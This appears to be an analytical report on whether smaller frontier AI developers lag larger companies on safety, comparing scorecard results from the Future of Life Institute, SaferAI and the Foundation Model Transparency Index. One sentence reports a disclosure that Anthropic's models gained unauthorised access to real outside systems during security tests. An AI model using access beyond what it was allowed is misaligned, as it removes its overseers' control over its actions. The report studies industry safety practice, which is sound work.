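# Do Smaller Frontier AI Developers Lag the Largest Companies on Safety? The Evidence

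## What counts as a smaller frontier developer and what counts as safety

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but the field also includes much smaller firms, such as Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada, and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot in China. Several outside organizations assess how these companies handle the risks of their models. Some publish scorecards, which grade companies on stated criteria. Others test the models themselves or keep trackers, which are continually updated lists of which companies have done a particular thing. Small companies often come out near the bottom. DeepSeek and Mistral took the last two of nine places in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit.

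Whether small developers lag on safety depends on which of several reasonable meanings we give to "small" and "safety". The bottom three companies in that index are xAI, which makes the Grok models, and, just below it, DeepSeek and Mistral. All three are small if xAI counts as a startup, but only two are if xAI is counted as part of its owner, Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) puts SpaceX's value at its stock-market listing in June 2026 at $1.77 trillion.

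Definitions of "frontier" also vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, defines a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. The Future of Life Institute instead selects companies that have released the most capable models, or that once did and still invest in new ones. It kept DeepSeek in the 2026 index although the company had no model in the top ten at the time of selection. A wider definition includes more small companies, but the ones it adds are further behind the leaders in capability, so they may also pose less of the risk that the scorecards cover.

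### Measures of size

Revenue is the easiest measure to find, though companies do not all count it the same way. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives third-quarter figures for OpenAI and Anthropic, with a warning that the two have historically calculated revenue differently. Figures for a single company can also differ. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $40 billion a year, while EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts its annualised revenue, the current sales pace projected over twelve months, at about $50 billion. Revenue can also change quickly. Anthropic's rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so a cut-off that classed it as small in 2025 could have classed it as large a year later.

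By headcount, though, Anthropic and OpenAI are both small beside Google or Meta. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, and OpenAI had about 4,500 in March with plans for about 8,000, according to a Financial Times report that Fortune (2026) relayed. But Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports revenue of $6.6 million per employee at Anthropic, close to Nvidia's $7.2 million, so headcount badly understates what the company can pay for. Headcount may still be the more useful measure for safety work, because people have to run the tests, write up the results and answer questionnaires from scorecard bodies, and a company with a few hundred employees has fewer to spare.

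Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Some laws base their thresholds on it because it is a rough guide to capability. Companies seldom publish it, so outsiders look at spending instead. According to Fried, Anthropic has $637 billion of computing commitments, though that sum presumably pays for both running models for customers and training new ones.

Valuation reflects what investors expect and can change sharply within hours. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, its shares briefly reached $114.99, valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). They closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). On the same share count, that is about $1.7 trillion, some $300 billion less than at the peak.

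Ownership complicates all of these measures. A small lab owned by a rich company can draw on its parent's money, computers and lawyers, and the parent's accounts combine the lab's finances with those of the rest of the company. Google, Meta and Alibaba, for example, earn most of their money from advertising, shopping and other businesses. SpaceX reports an AI segment, but that segment includes the social network X and computing capacity leased to Anthropic and Google, as well as Grok (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*).

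The eleven developers compare as follows. A dash marks a figure that none of the sources named above contains.

| Developer | Ownership | Revenue, third quarter 2026 | Staff | Valuation | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed since November 2026 | about $17 billion | 5,300 (September) | about $1.7 trillion (November 19) | The Straits Times, Nolan, Stan |
| OpenAI | Private | $10 billion | about 4,500 (March) | $1.25 trillion (funding round, November) | The Straits Times, Fortune |
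| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, Google's parent | — | — | — | — |
| Meta | Laboratory within a listed group | — | — | — | — |
| Alibaba | Cloud division of a listed group | — | — | — | — |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX | $7.56 billion (SpaceX's whole AI segment) | — | $1.77 trillion (all of SpaceX, June) | Gerut, Nolan |
| Z.ai | Independent, China | — | — | — | — |
| DeepSeek | Independent, China | — | — | — | — |
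| Mistral | Independent, France | — | — | — | — |
| Cohere | Independent, Canada | — | — | — | — |
| Moonshot | Independent, China | — | — | — | — |

The gaps in the revenue data matter little for sorting the companies into large and small, because Mistral, Cohere, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot all have far lower sales than Anthropic and OpenAI. But the gaps rule out finer comparisons, such as testing whether safety scores rise steadily with revenue.

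### Companies that fit no size class neatly

Anthropic and OpenAI began as startups but now have very large revenues. Anthropic was founded only in 2021 and published its first safety framework in 2023, well before its revenue grew large, so its present size cannot explain why it wrote one. It is also not fully independent. Nearly half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Fried points out that the three companies are also its investors, suppliers and competitors.

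xAI became part of SpaceX in a merger that closed in February 2026, as Tunguz (2026) notes in an analysis of SpaceX's share prospectus. (Some outlets now call it SpaceXAI.) Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) gives the AI unit's revenue for the first quarter of 2026 as $818 million. Two quarters later it was more than nine times that, but leased computing accounts for an unknown part of the rise. Anthropic alone expects its payments to SpaceX to reach $3.1 billion a month. So xAI's parent is rich enough to be a landlord to the largest companies, and yet the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. A wealthy owner makes safety work affordable, which is some way short of making it happen.

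Until recently, DeepSeek could fairly be called the side project of a hedge fund. The Chinese fund High-Flyer paid for it, and Liang Wenfeng founded both. In 2026 DeepSeek began to take outside money. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, describes a round in June that Liang led himself, which kept him in control. By November a further round had brought in the internet group Tencent, the battery maker CATL and the telecoms operators China Mobile and China Telecom, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). DeepSeek is still a small company, but with these investors, a shortage of money is a weaker excuse for missing safety work than it would be at a firm that needs each new funding round to keep operating.

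Based on these facts, the largest companies are Anthropic, OpenAI and the technology groups with frontier models (Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba). The smaller developers are the independents with far less revenue, staff and computing power, namely Mistral, Cohere, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot. xAI doesn't fit clearly into either group, so any comparison that includes it is worth making twice, once with xAI among the large companies and once without it.

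### Promises, practice and behaviour

"Safety" covers several dangers, of which Brundage and colleagues list four: people misusing a model, for instance to carry out cyberattacks; a model acting in ways its developer did not intend; theft of the model or of users' data; and harms that emerge from wide use, such as addiction or encouragement of self-harm. A company can be careful about one danger but not another, and an overall grade combines them in a way that depends on what the graders chose to examine.

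The evidence also comes in several kinds, and a company can do better on one than on another. The most visible kind is companies' written promises. A safety framework is a document describing how a company will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. Many frameworks stem from the Seoul commitments, formally the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, whose signatories promised to publish one. Outsiders can easily check whether a framework exists and, with more effort, grade its text. But companies can change their promises. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models came close to dangerous thresholds.

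Safety also includes practice, meaning whether a company actually runs the tests, who inside it can stop a release, and whether staff can report a problem safely. Pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body tests a model before its public release, is part of practice. Much of what outsiders know about practice comes from system cards, which developers publish alongside a model to describe its capabilities, its limits and the tests they ran on it. The obvious weakness of these cards is that developers write them about their own models. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also says it struggles to distinguish a company that does little from one that publishes little.

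That second admission matters a lot for small developers, because a firm with a few hundred employees that tests its models competently but never writes up the tests looks the same on paper as a firm that tests nothing. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to settle such cases by examining internal records and interviewing staff, but they consider the two strictest of their four proposed audit levels infeasible for now. Most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products.

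Behaviour covers how often models help with harmful requests, how easily attackers get past their safeguards, and what incidents they cause. A company's silence helps or hurts it less here, because anyone with access to a model can test it. But these tests cannot detect problems elsewhere in the company, such as poor protection against theft or a dangerous system used only internally. The Future of Life Institute treats results on standard safety tests as a lower bound and says they probably understate real harm.

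A developer can do well on one layer of safety and poorly on another. Alibaba had published no safety framework by the time of the 2026 index, yet its models did better on safety benchmarks than the index's reviewers, a panel of outside experts, expected. Anthropic has one of the more detailed frameworks in the industry, but Nolan reports that it disclosed in its share prospectus that its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. It also estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. Few small developers have released anything so unflattering about themselves, which could mean either that they have had fewer such problems or that nobody has counted them.

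### Lagging and differing in kind

Saying that small developers lag on safety means that they make similar products with similar risks to those of the largest companies but have done less to address those risks. They could catch up by doing what the leaders already do, so if they do lag, one would expect them to add the missing safety measures as they grow.

The rival view is that small developers differ in kind, with products, risks, legal duties or disclosure practices different enough that a single scale misleads. Mistral took this view after coming last in the 2026 index, telling the news agency AFP that the index's framework did not suit its approach to developing models (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, by contrast, grade against absolute standards, with the same expectations "regardless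 of company size or geography".

The clearest difference in kind between developers' products is whether they are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A developer that keeps its model on its own computers can watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw the model, but once it releases the weights, it can do none of this for copies that other people hold. Customer monitoring is therefore a poor measure of an open-weight developer's safety. Testing before release is more informative because the release is irreversible.

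Developers also differ in their legal duties and in how much they disclose. Chinese developers work under binding national rules, and the Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers a guide to those rules so they do not judge Chinese companies by American and European publishing habits. The reviewers still marked Chinese developers down for leaving safety to the government. Anthropic was selling shares to the American public, so it published a prospectus of more than 300 pages, about 94 of them on risks. DeepSeek had announced nothing about its November funding round, and its investors' names became known through company registration records.

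However, a difference in kind does not prove equal safety. A model that can help someone attack a power grid can do so whether its developer employs 300 people or 30,000, which is the best argument for judging all developers on a single scale. The argument is weaker for some scorecard items, such as a detailed whistleblowing policy, which plausibly does more good in a company of 5,000 than in one where everybody knows the chief executive.

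So the dispute is better settled by judging each safety measure separately. A small developer lags if it lacks a measure that would make its own models safer, but if the measure would do nothing for a product like its own, the flaw is in the rating scale. Open-weight models are a harder case because a safeguard may be useful but impossible to apply. For example, no developer can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. This is a difference in kind, but it still adds risk, which the developer took on when it chose to release the weights.

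The effect of size is also hard to isolate because small developers tend to share other features. Z.ai and DeepSeek, for example, are both Chinese and release open-weight models. Alibaba is a useful comparison because it shares both features but is very large. If its safety results resemble those of Z.ai and DeepSeek, country or open-weight release is a more likely explanation than size.

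## SaferAI's ratings of published safety frameworks

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, grades only the text of companies' safety frameworks, while the Future of Life Institute's index combines several kinds of evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the twelve companies that signed the Seoul commitments and then published a framework. In the March 2026 version, Anthropic comes first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%.

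Cohere and Magic, an American startup that builds models for programming, are the only clearly smaller developers among the twelve companies rated. Both finished in the bottom three, with the South Korean internet group Naver between them. SaferAI did not rate Mistral, Z.ai or DeepSeek because they had not published a framework.

### How SaferAI scores a framework

SaferAI took the marking scheme's 65 criteria from an earlier proposal, published by its own staff, to adapt risk management from industries such as nuclear power and aviation to AI. Those industries had decades to develop their practices, and Stelling and colleagues call the scheme's standard aspirational, so a low mark doesn't mean a company is unusually careless.

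The criteria fall into four dimensions, each making up a quarter of the total score. Risk identification covers how a company decides which dangers to watch, searches for new ones, and works out how each could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept, which test results would indicate too much risk, and how strong its safeguards must then be. Risk treatment covers the safeguards and the checks that they keep working. Risk governance covers who makes the decisions, who can challenge them, and who audits the results.

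SaferAI scores each company at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A company gets 0% if it never mentions the subject, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. SaferAI then takes weighted averages, first within small groups of criteria and then within each dimension. On some criteria, a company can get full marks in more than one way. For example, a company that does little rigorous testing in-house can still get full marks if outsiders do the testing, which ought to help companies with few staff.

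One researcher gave the initial marks for risk identification, risk analysis and risk treatment, and another gave those for governance. Two more then reviewed all the marks for consistency across companies. Rating twelve companies on 65 criteria produced 780 marks, and SaferAI published more than 100,000 words explaining them and suggesting improvements.

SaferAI scores a company higher for writing "we will" than "we may consider", because outsiders can't hold a company to something it only said it might do. xAI lost marks this way in 2025. In its February framework, it said it would notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, but by August it had changed this to "may notify". Google DeepMind similarly weakened its promise to keep its safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) up to date.

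### One criterion, two companies

One of the 65 criteria concerns the risks a company chooses not to track. A company can do well on it by covering every major risk on SaferAI's list or by justifying each omission. The listed risks are cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation of people; and loss of control over AI systems, including systems that carry out AI research on their own. SaferAI accepts justifications based on published research, the company's own threat analysis if enough of it is disclosed, or the judgement of named outside experts. It gives further credit to a company that lists the risks it might track in future and what would make it start.

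OpenAI scored 50%. It publishes the criteria a risk must meet before the company will track it, such as being plausible, measurable and severe, but it doesn't explain which criteria the excluded risks fail.

Cohere scored 10% on this criterion, while Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all scored 0%. Cohere's framework leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, along with models that act autonomously or copy themselves. It at least gives a reason, arguing that studies of these dangers are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency" and often lack a clear account of how the harm would come about. But this is a general complaint about a body of research, and thin evidence about a danger doesn't show that the danger is small. A cautious company might just as well respond to immature research by running its own tests.

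This criterion is worth 5% of the overall score, because it makes up half of its group, the group makes up 40% of risk identification, and risk identification makes up a quarter of the total. OpenAI gains 2.5 points from it and Cohere gains 0.5, which accounts for 2 of the 25 points between them overall. The other 23 points come from the remaining 64 criteria, mostly in similarly small amounts.

SaferAI set the weights by its own judgement, and some are surprising. A company can gain more by explaining which risks it ignores than by committing to halt development when its safeguards fall short, which is worth only 3.25% of the total.

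### The twelve scores

The last row of the table combines the best mark that any company achieved on each criterion, which SaferAI calls the peer ceiling.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
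| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Peer ceiling | 51% | 75% | 54% | 28% | 47% |

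Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon all scored at least 18%, while Magic and Cohere scored 11% and 8%. xAI scored 16%, between the two groups, so the ordering holds whether it counts as large or small. The smaller developers therefore trail in these ratings, but the large companies differ even more from one another. Anthropic scored 16 points higher than Microsoft, which scored only 10 points higher than Cohere, and a lack of resources does not plausibly explain Microsoft's gap with Anthropic.

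Small differences in the middle of the table mean little. The totals in the paper's appendix are as much as one point higher than those in its main table, and some individual marks differ by much more. The order of Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA could easily change if another team scored the frameworks.

A company that matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues take this as a sign that companies could write much stronger frameworks. The room for improvement is greatest in governance, where companies can adopt practices from banks and nuclear operators. It is smallest in risk analysis, where even the combined best practices score only 28% and better methods may not exist yet.

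On 24 of the 65 criteria, the top mark went to a company outside the leading labs (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). Naver scored 90% for committing to repeat its evaluations every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold, while OpenAI and Meta scored 0% on the same criterion. Cohere, which came last overall, had the highest mark for ranking risks by likelihood and severity.

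### What Magic and Cohere left out

Cohere's biggest omission is testing for dangerous capabilities. It scored 0% on all the criteria in this group, which cover how hard a company tries to draw out a model's abilities, how often it repeats the tests, and whether outsiders check the results. It also scored 0% on safeguards against loss of control and on board oversight, and only 10% on who decides whether a model is released, because its account was too vague. It received partial credit for giving its chief scientist authority over risk and for hiring outsiders to probe its security. It scored 50% on sharing test results, twice as much as Meta or Amazon.

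Some of Cohere's zeros are in areas where the whole industry scored poorly. No company scored above 10% on looking for risks that nobody has yet identified, and Anthropic and OpenAI, like Cohere, scored 0%. The median score for loss-of-control safeguards was 6%.

SaferAI's criteria may also fit Cohere badly, because they are mainly about catastrophes. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise risks in particular areas of use and do not focus solely on catastrophes. If Cohere's models can't help anyone build a weapon, detailed plans for that danger would do little good, and their absence would reflect a different kind of business. But Cohere has to test its models to know whether they can help, and it scored zero on capability testing. This defence would be much stronger if Cohere had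 committed to running the tests and said what it would do if the results got worse.

Magic's gaps are different, as it wrote far less about how it would respond to dangerous capabilities than about how it would identify them. It scored 50% for its coverage of the main risks, as much as Anthropic and more than Microsoft or Amazon. Its 25% for setting numerical danger thresholds was low, but no company scored higher. It also made a partial commitment to regular testing. However, it scored 6% on security measures to protect its models from theft, and 0% both on checking that safeguards continue to work and on sharing test results. It named no executives responsible for particular risks and set out no procedure for staff to report violations.

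Some of these practices are more reasonable to expect of a startup than others. An internal audit department makes more sense at a company with thousands of employees, but OpenAI, Meta and Amazon also scored 0% on internal audit, so Magic didn't lag behind them there. A procedure for reporting violations takes a page to write and costs little to run. Naming the person who owns each risk also costs little, and may be easier in a small company than in a large one. I/O-heavy security and repeated expert testing are expensive, and a small developer could reasonably argue that it should share or buy them instead of building them alone.

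### Why G42 scores above most of the giants

G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, came third with 24%, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon. Its lead over Meta and Google DeepMind comes entirely from governance, because its average across the other three dimensions is about 20%, lower than their averages of about 23% each.

G42 was the only company to describe a proper management committee for AI risk. It lists the committee's four members by post, including the general counsel and the head of technology risk. It also commits to an annual external audit and specifies what it will share with other companies and the United Arab Emirates government. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, by contrast, replaced the three internal councils named in an earlier version with an unspecified "appropriate governance function". Google DeepMind scored 11% on governance, one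 percentage point more than Magic.

Stelling and colleagues offer two explanations for why some companies outside the leading labs scored well. The leaders may have something to learn from them, or companies with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. For example, G42 ties its security measures to levels of capability, and the measures for the higher levels are easy to promise if the company doesn't expect its models to reach those levels soon. G42's annual audit is harder to explain this way, because it is due regardless of what the models can do.

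G42 also had the advantage of SaferAI's help in writing its framework, which the paper discloses in its footnotes. This doesn't prove that the scorers were lenient, and advice from people who have spent years thinking about risk management may well have improved the framework. But a company that gets help from its future raters has a good idea of what they want to see, so its score is poor evidence of how similar companies would do alone.

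The published marks don't settle whether SaferAI favoured G42. For its commitment to internal audits, G42 receives 10% in one passage of the paper, 25% in two others and 50% in the appendix. Microsoft's mark on the same criterion also varies, from 50% to 75%, so this looks like careless editing, not favouritism. The discrepancy changes G42's total by only about a point, and the median would stay at 18% without G42. The conflict of interest matters more for the argument that a company doesn't need to be a giant or a leading lab to write a good framework, because G42 is the best example in the table and the only one whose framework SaferAI helped to create.

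### The limits of scoring documents

SaferAI used to rate companies on system cards, research papers and other public documents as well as their frameworks. Chow (2024) reported on its first ratings in October 2024, when xAI came last. SaferAI scored companies out of 5 and considered a score above 4 strong. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* explained that all of the companies were still far from that level.

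SaferAI later narrowed the ratings to frameworks, partly out of fairness to small companies. Large developers publish much more, so a scorer who reads everything has more chances to give them credit. System cards also vary in detail, even between models from the same company. And a research paper may describe something a company did once and then abandoned. A 2022 Anthropic paper, for example, describes open-ended testing for unknown dangers, but outsiders can't tell from it whether the company still does such testing.

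The change reduces large companies' advantage but does not remove it. Amazon scored highest on security measures, at 74%, with nearly three pages of detail on matters such as its encryption standards. Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses and presumably had most of that material already. A startup would have to build the systems, or rent them from a company like Amazon, before it could describe them.

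A framework is also only a set of promises. xAI committed to sharing its evaluation results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. SaferAI still gave xAI 75% for its commitment to tell the public about risks, because the method gives credit for a promise whether or not the company keeps it. The ratings can also understate a company's safety, since one with careful staff but a short framework would score badly. Stelling and colleagues reply that their criteria cover things a company ought to document in public, so a low score probably indicates inadequate risk management. That's a fair standard for accountability, but Cohere's 8% is much better evidence that its framework is thin than that its engineering is careless.

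SaferAI also does not judge the quality of the promised measures. A company can score well with a clear danger threshold set so high that no model will cross it before causing harm, or with an outside auditor who lacks the expertise to find anything. To detect such problems, the scorers would need internal records and test data, which no company in the ratings has given them.

The choice of evidence can even reverse the order of two large companies. Meta narrowly beats Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings because it makes more explicit commitments, but Google DeepMind does better in the Future of Life Institute's index and on AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, both of which consider a wider range of evidence. If the choice of evidence matters this much for companies with hundreds of pages of public material, it must matter at least as much for a small developer's ranking.

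### Frameworks that have changed since

The scores also apply to documents that companies keep rewriting. SaferAI rated version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, from May 2025. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a substantially different version, which Anthropic released on February 24, 2026. The company dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally, though it explained its reasons at length. The framework had reached version 3.4 by July 8, 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes sections on regular risk reports and external review.

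The old score of 34% does not automatically apply to the new text. External review could raise some of Anthropic's marks, and the loss of the pause commitment would lower another. But Anthropic scored only 50% on the pause criterion, so even a fall to zero would reduce its overall score by about 1.6 points. This would barely affect the ranking, although many people would regard the pause commitment as the most important one in the document.

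Two companies revised their frameworks while SaferAI was still scoring them, and both lost marks. xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had set a threshold for AI that doubles the 2020 to 2024 pace of AI research, but replaced it with a vaguer reference to substantial acceleration. It also began allowing release decisions to consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models, which lets a company use a competitor's weaker safeguards to excuse its own.

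These retreats narrow the gap between large and small companies even though the small ones have not improved. Neither Magic nor Cohere updated its framework during the study, so their marks did not change. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute credited five companies with publishing and updating fuller frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The first four are among the largest companies, and xAI belongs to one.

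## Scorecards that cover more small companies

SaferAI could rate only companies that had published a safety framework, so it included only two clearly smaller developers. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other American universities, doesn't require one. It measures how much companies disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies. Writer and AI21 Labs, two small firms that sell AI to businesses, came second and third, well above OpenAI, Google and Meta. Mistral came eleventh, and xAI shared last place with Midjourney, which makes image generators.

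### How companies took part

The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four concern what goes into a model, such as training data, human labour, computing power and energy. Thirty concern the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards, and 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

In spring 2025 the team asked 23 companies to answer all 100 questions themselves. The project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that seven agreed (30%), down from 74% a year earlier. For six others, the team compiled the answers from public documents with help from an AI agent. The agent found material that the human searchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, so a blank in these reports may only mean that the search missed the relevant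 document.

The remaining ten companies got no score. Cohere declined, as did the much larger Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, didn't reply. One company said its team was too busy to prepare a report, but Wan and colleagues don't name it, so we can't tell whether it was a small firm.

Two researchers scored every answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then correct or add to their draft reports, which raised scores by almost ten points on average. AI21 Labs gained 19 of its 66 points this way.

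The totals below appear in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field. The two subtotals are its percentages by topic, converted into points.

| Company | Total (of 100) | Training data and computing (of 26) | Risks and safeguards (of 10) | Who compiled the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 26 | 9 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | 18 | 4 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 13 | 6 | Company |
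| Anthropic | 46 | 3 | 7 | Index team |
| Google | 41 | 5 | 3 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | 3 | 5 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | 1 | 7 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 7 | 2 | Index team |
| Meta | 31 | 7 | 1 | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | 4 | 0 | Index team |
| Mistral | 18 | 0 | 1 | Index team |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 | 0 | Index team |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0 | Index team |

The table includes six of the largest companies (Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba), which average 36.3. The five small independents (Writer, AI21 Labs, DeepSeek, Mistral and Midjourney) average 40.4, but their lead depends on how xAI and IBM are classified. If xAI counts as small, the small companies' average falls to 36.0. If IBM counts as large, as it would by revenue or staff, the large companies' average rises to 44.7. Even without these changes, the large companies have the higher median, at 37 compared with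 32.

Wan and colleagues divide the companies into established firms and startups, with OpenAI and Anthropic among the startups. They report an average of 46.4 for established firms and 35.6 for startups, but the final scores average 41.0 and 40.4. Size therefore explains very little of the ranking, however one groups the companies.

The scores of Writer and AI21 Labs are also weak evidence about smaller frontier developers. The AI Safety Index, which selects companies for the capability of their models, includes neither. Of the small companies in the table, it includes only DeepSeek and Mistral. Their scores in the table, 32 and 18 points, are both below the average for the largest companies, though DeepSeek is just ahead of Meta and six points ahead of Alibaba.

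### What put Writer and AI21 Labs ahead

Writer leads OpenAI by 37 points, and 17 come from the indicators on training data and computing. Writer scored on all nine computing indicators, which include the energy and water used in training, while OpenAI scored on none. Another nine points come from indicators on who uses the model, how much they use it and what it does for them. The same topics account for 22 points of Writer's 31-point lead over Google. AI21 Labs got 11 of the 12 points for explaining how it acquired its data, compared with four each for Google and Meta and one for OpenAI.

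Large companies have reasons to keep this information private. Google told the index team that exact computing figures could reveal trade secrets and help outsiders reverse-engineer its models. Several developers also face copyright lawsuits, which make it risky to describe training data. Wan and colleagues observe that smaller companies tend to be more willing to say how they build their models, while large ones put more resources into writing policies on acceptable use, model behaviour and privacy.

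The type of customer a company serves predicts its score better than its size does. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) average 68 points, and the seven that serve both businesses and consumers average 30. But all four business-focused companies also wrote their own answers, and the seven companies that did so average 54 points, against 25 for the six that didn't.

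Part of that difference comes from the method. On 59% of the indicators about what goes into a model, only companies that wrote their own answers scored any points, because outsiders cannot find information such as an internal organisation chart. The companies that took part also seem to be more open overall. On six indicators based on public material, such as released code or terms of use, they averaged 4.6 points and the others averaged 3.5.

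Mistral's fall from 55 points in 2024 to 18 in 2025 has several causes. It stopped answering the questionnaire, and its flagship model changed from an open-weight one to a closed one. The team also rewrote the questions, keeping only nine of the 100 unchanged. Even so, Mistral scored on none of the 34 indicators about what goes into a model. Absence from the questionnaire isn't much of an excuse for a score that low, since Anthropic didn't fill it in either and came fourth. (Anthropic did comment on its draft report, as did DeepSeek.)

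### Why disclosure differs from safety

Transparency is connected to safety because outsiders can't check a safeguard they know nothing about. But a high transparency score doesn't necessarily mean that a company's models are unlikely to cause harm, since the index often gives a company a point for disclosing that it has no safeguard.

In Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, Writer earned points for stating that it has no reward programme for people who find flaws in its model, no watermark on its outputs, no guidance on responsible use and no programme for outside researchers. It earned another for saying that it doesn't know the working conditions of the people who produce its data. Four of its five points for usage data went to answers that contain no usage data. The marking note on each of those four reads "Company acknowledges no disclosure", which is also the note on Writer's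 zero for not publishing its system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model). Without these nine points Writer would have 63, still far ahead of Anthropic, so they don't explain its rank, but they show that a point can be weak evidence of protection.

Writer did less well on the indicators most closely related to safety. It scored zero for publishing the results of risk tests at release, which only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI had done. It got the point for outside evaluation before release by naming the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which Writer itself described as an evaluation of the model's capabilities. Its risk thresholds cover toxic language, factual errors, bias and leaks of personal data, but not weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

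Writer's 72 points are poor evidence about the catastrophic risks that SaferAI's criteria cover, but none of this makes the company reckless. Four of the 22 people on its model team, a substantial share, work on adversarial testing and safety auditing. Because its customers are banks and insurers, it may be right to worry most about errors and leaked data.

The results on the ten indicators for risks and safeguards differ from the totals. The six largest companies average 3.8 points and the five small independents 2.6. Anthropic and OpenAI have seven points each, DeepSeek has two and Mistral has one. Scores vary widely among the large companies here too, with one point for Meta and none for Alibaba.

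DeepSeek is the clearest case of a small frontier developer that is ahead on one kind of disclosure and behind on another. It scored seven points for training data and computing, as many as Meta and more than Google, Amazon, Anthropic or OpenAI. It disclosed how long its final training run took and what hardware it used. But it scored zero on every indicator about monitoring after release or protecting products built on its model from attack.

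Cost probably explains some of this pattern. Describing how a model was built takes a few weeks of staff time, and a challenger may gain attention by publishing what its larger rivals keep secret. Testing whether the model can help with a cyberattack requires specialists, and the results may embarrass the company. Wan and colleagues add that publishing results on risks could expose a company to lawsuits, whereas good results on capabilities help sell the product. Those legal and commercial incentives apply to companies of every size, and the index found less disclosure about risks than about capabilities across the whole sample.

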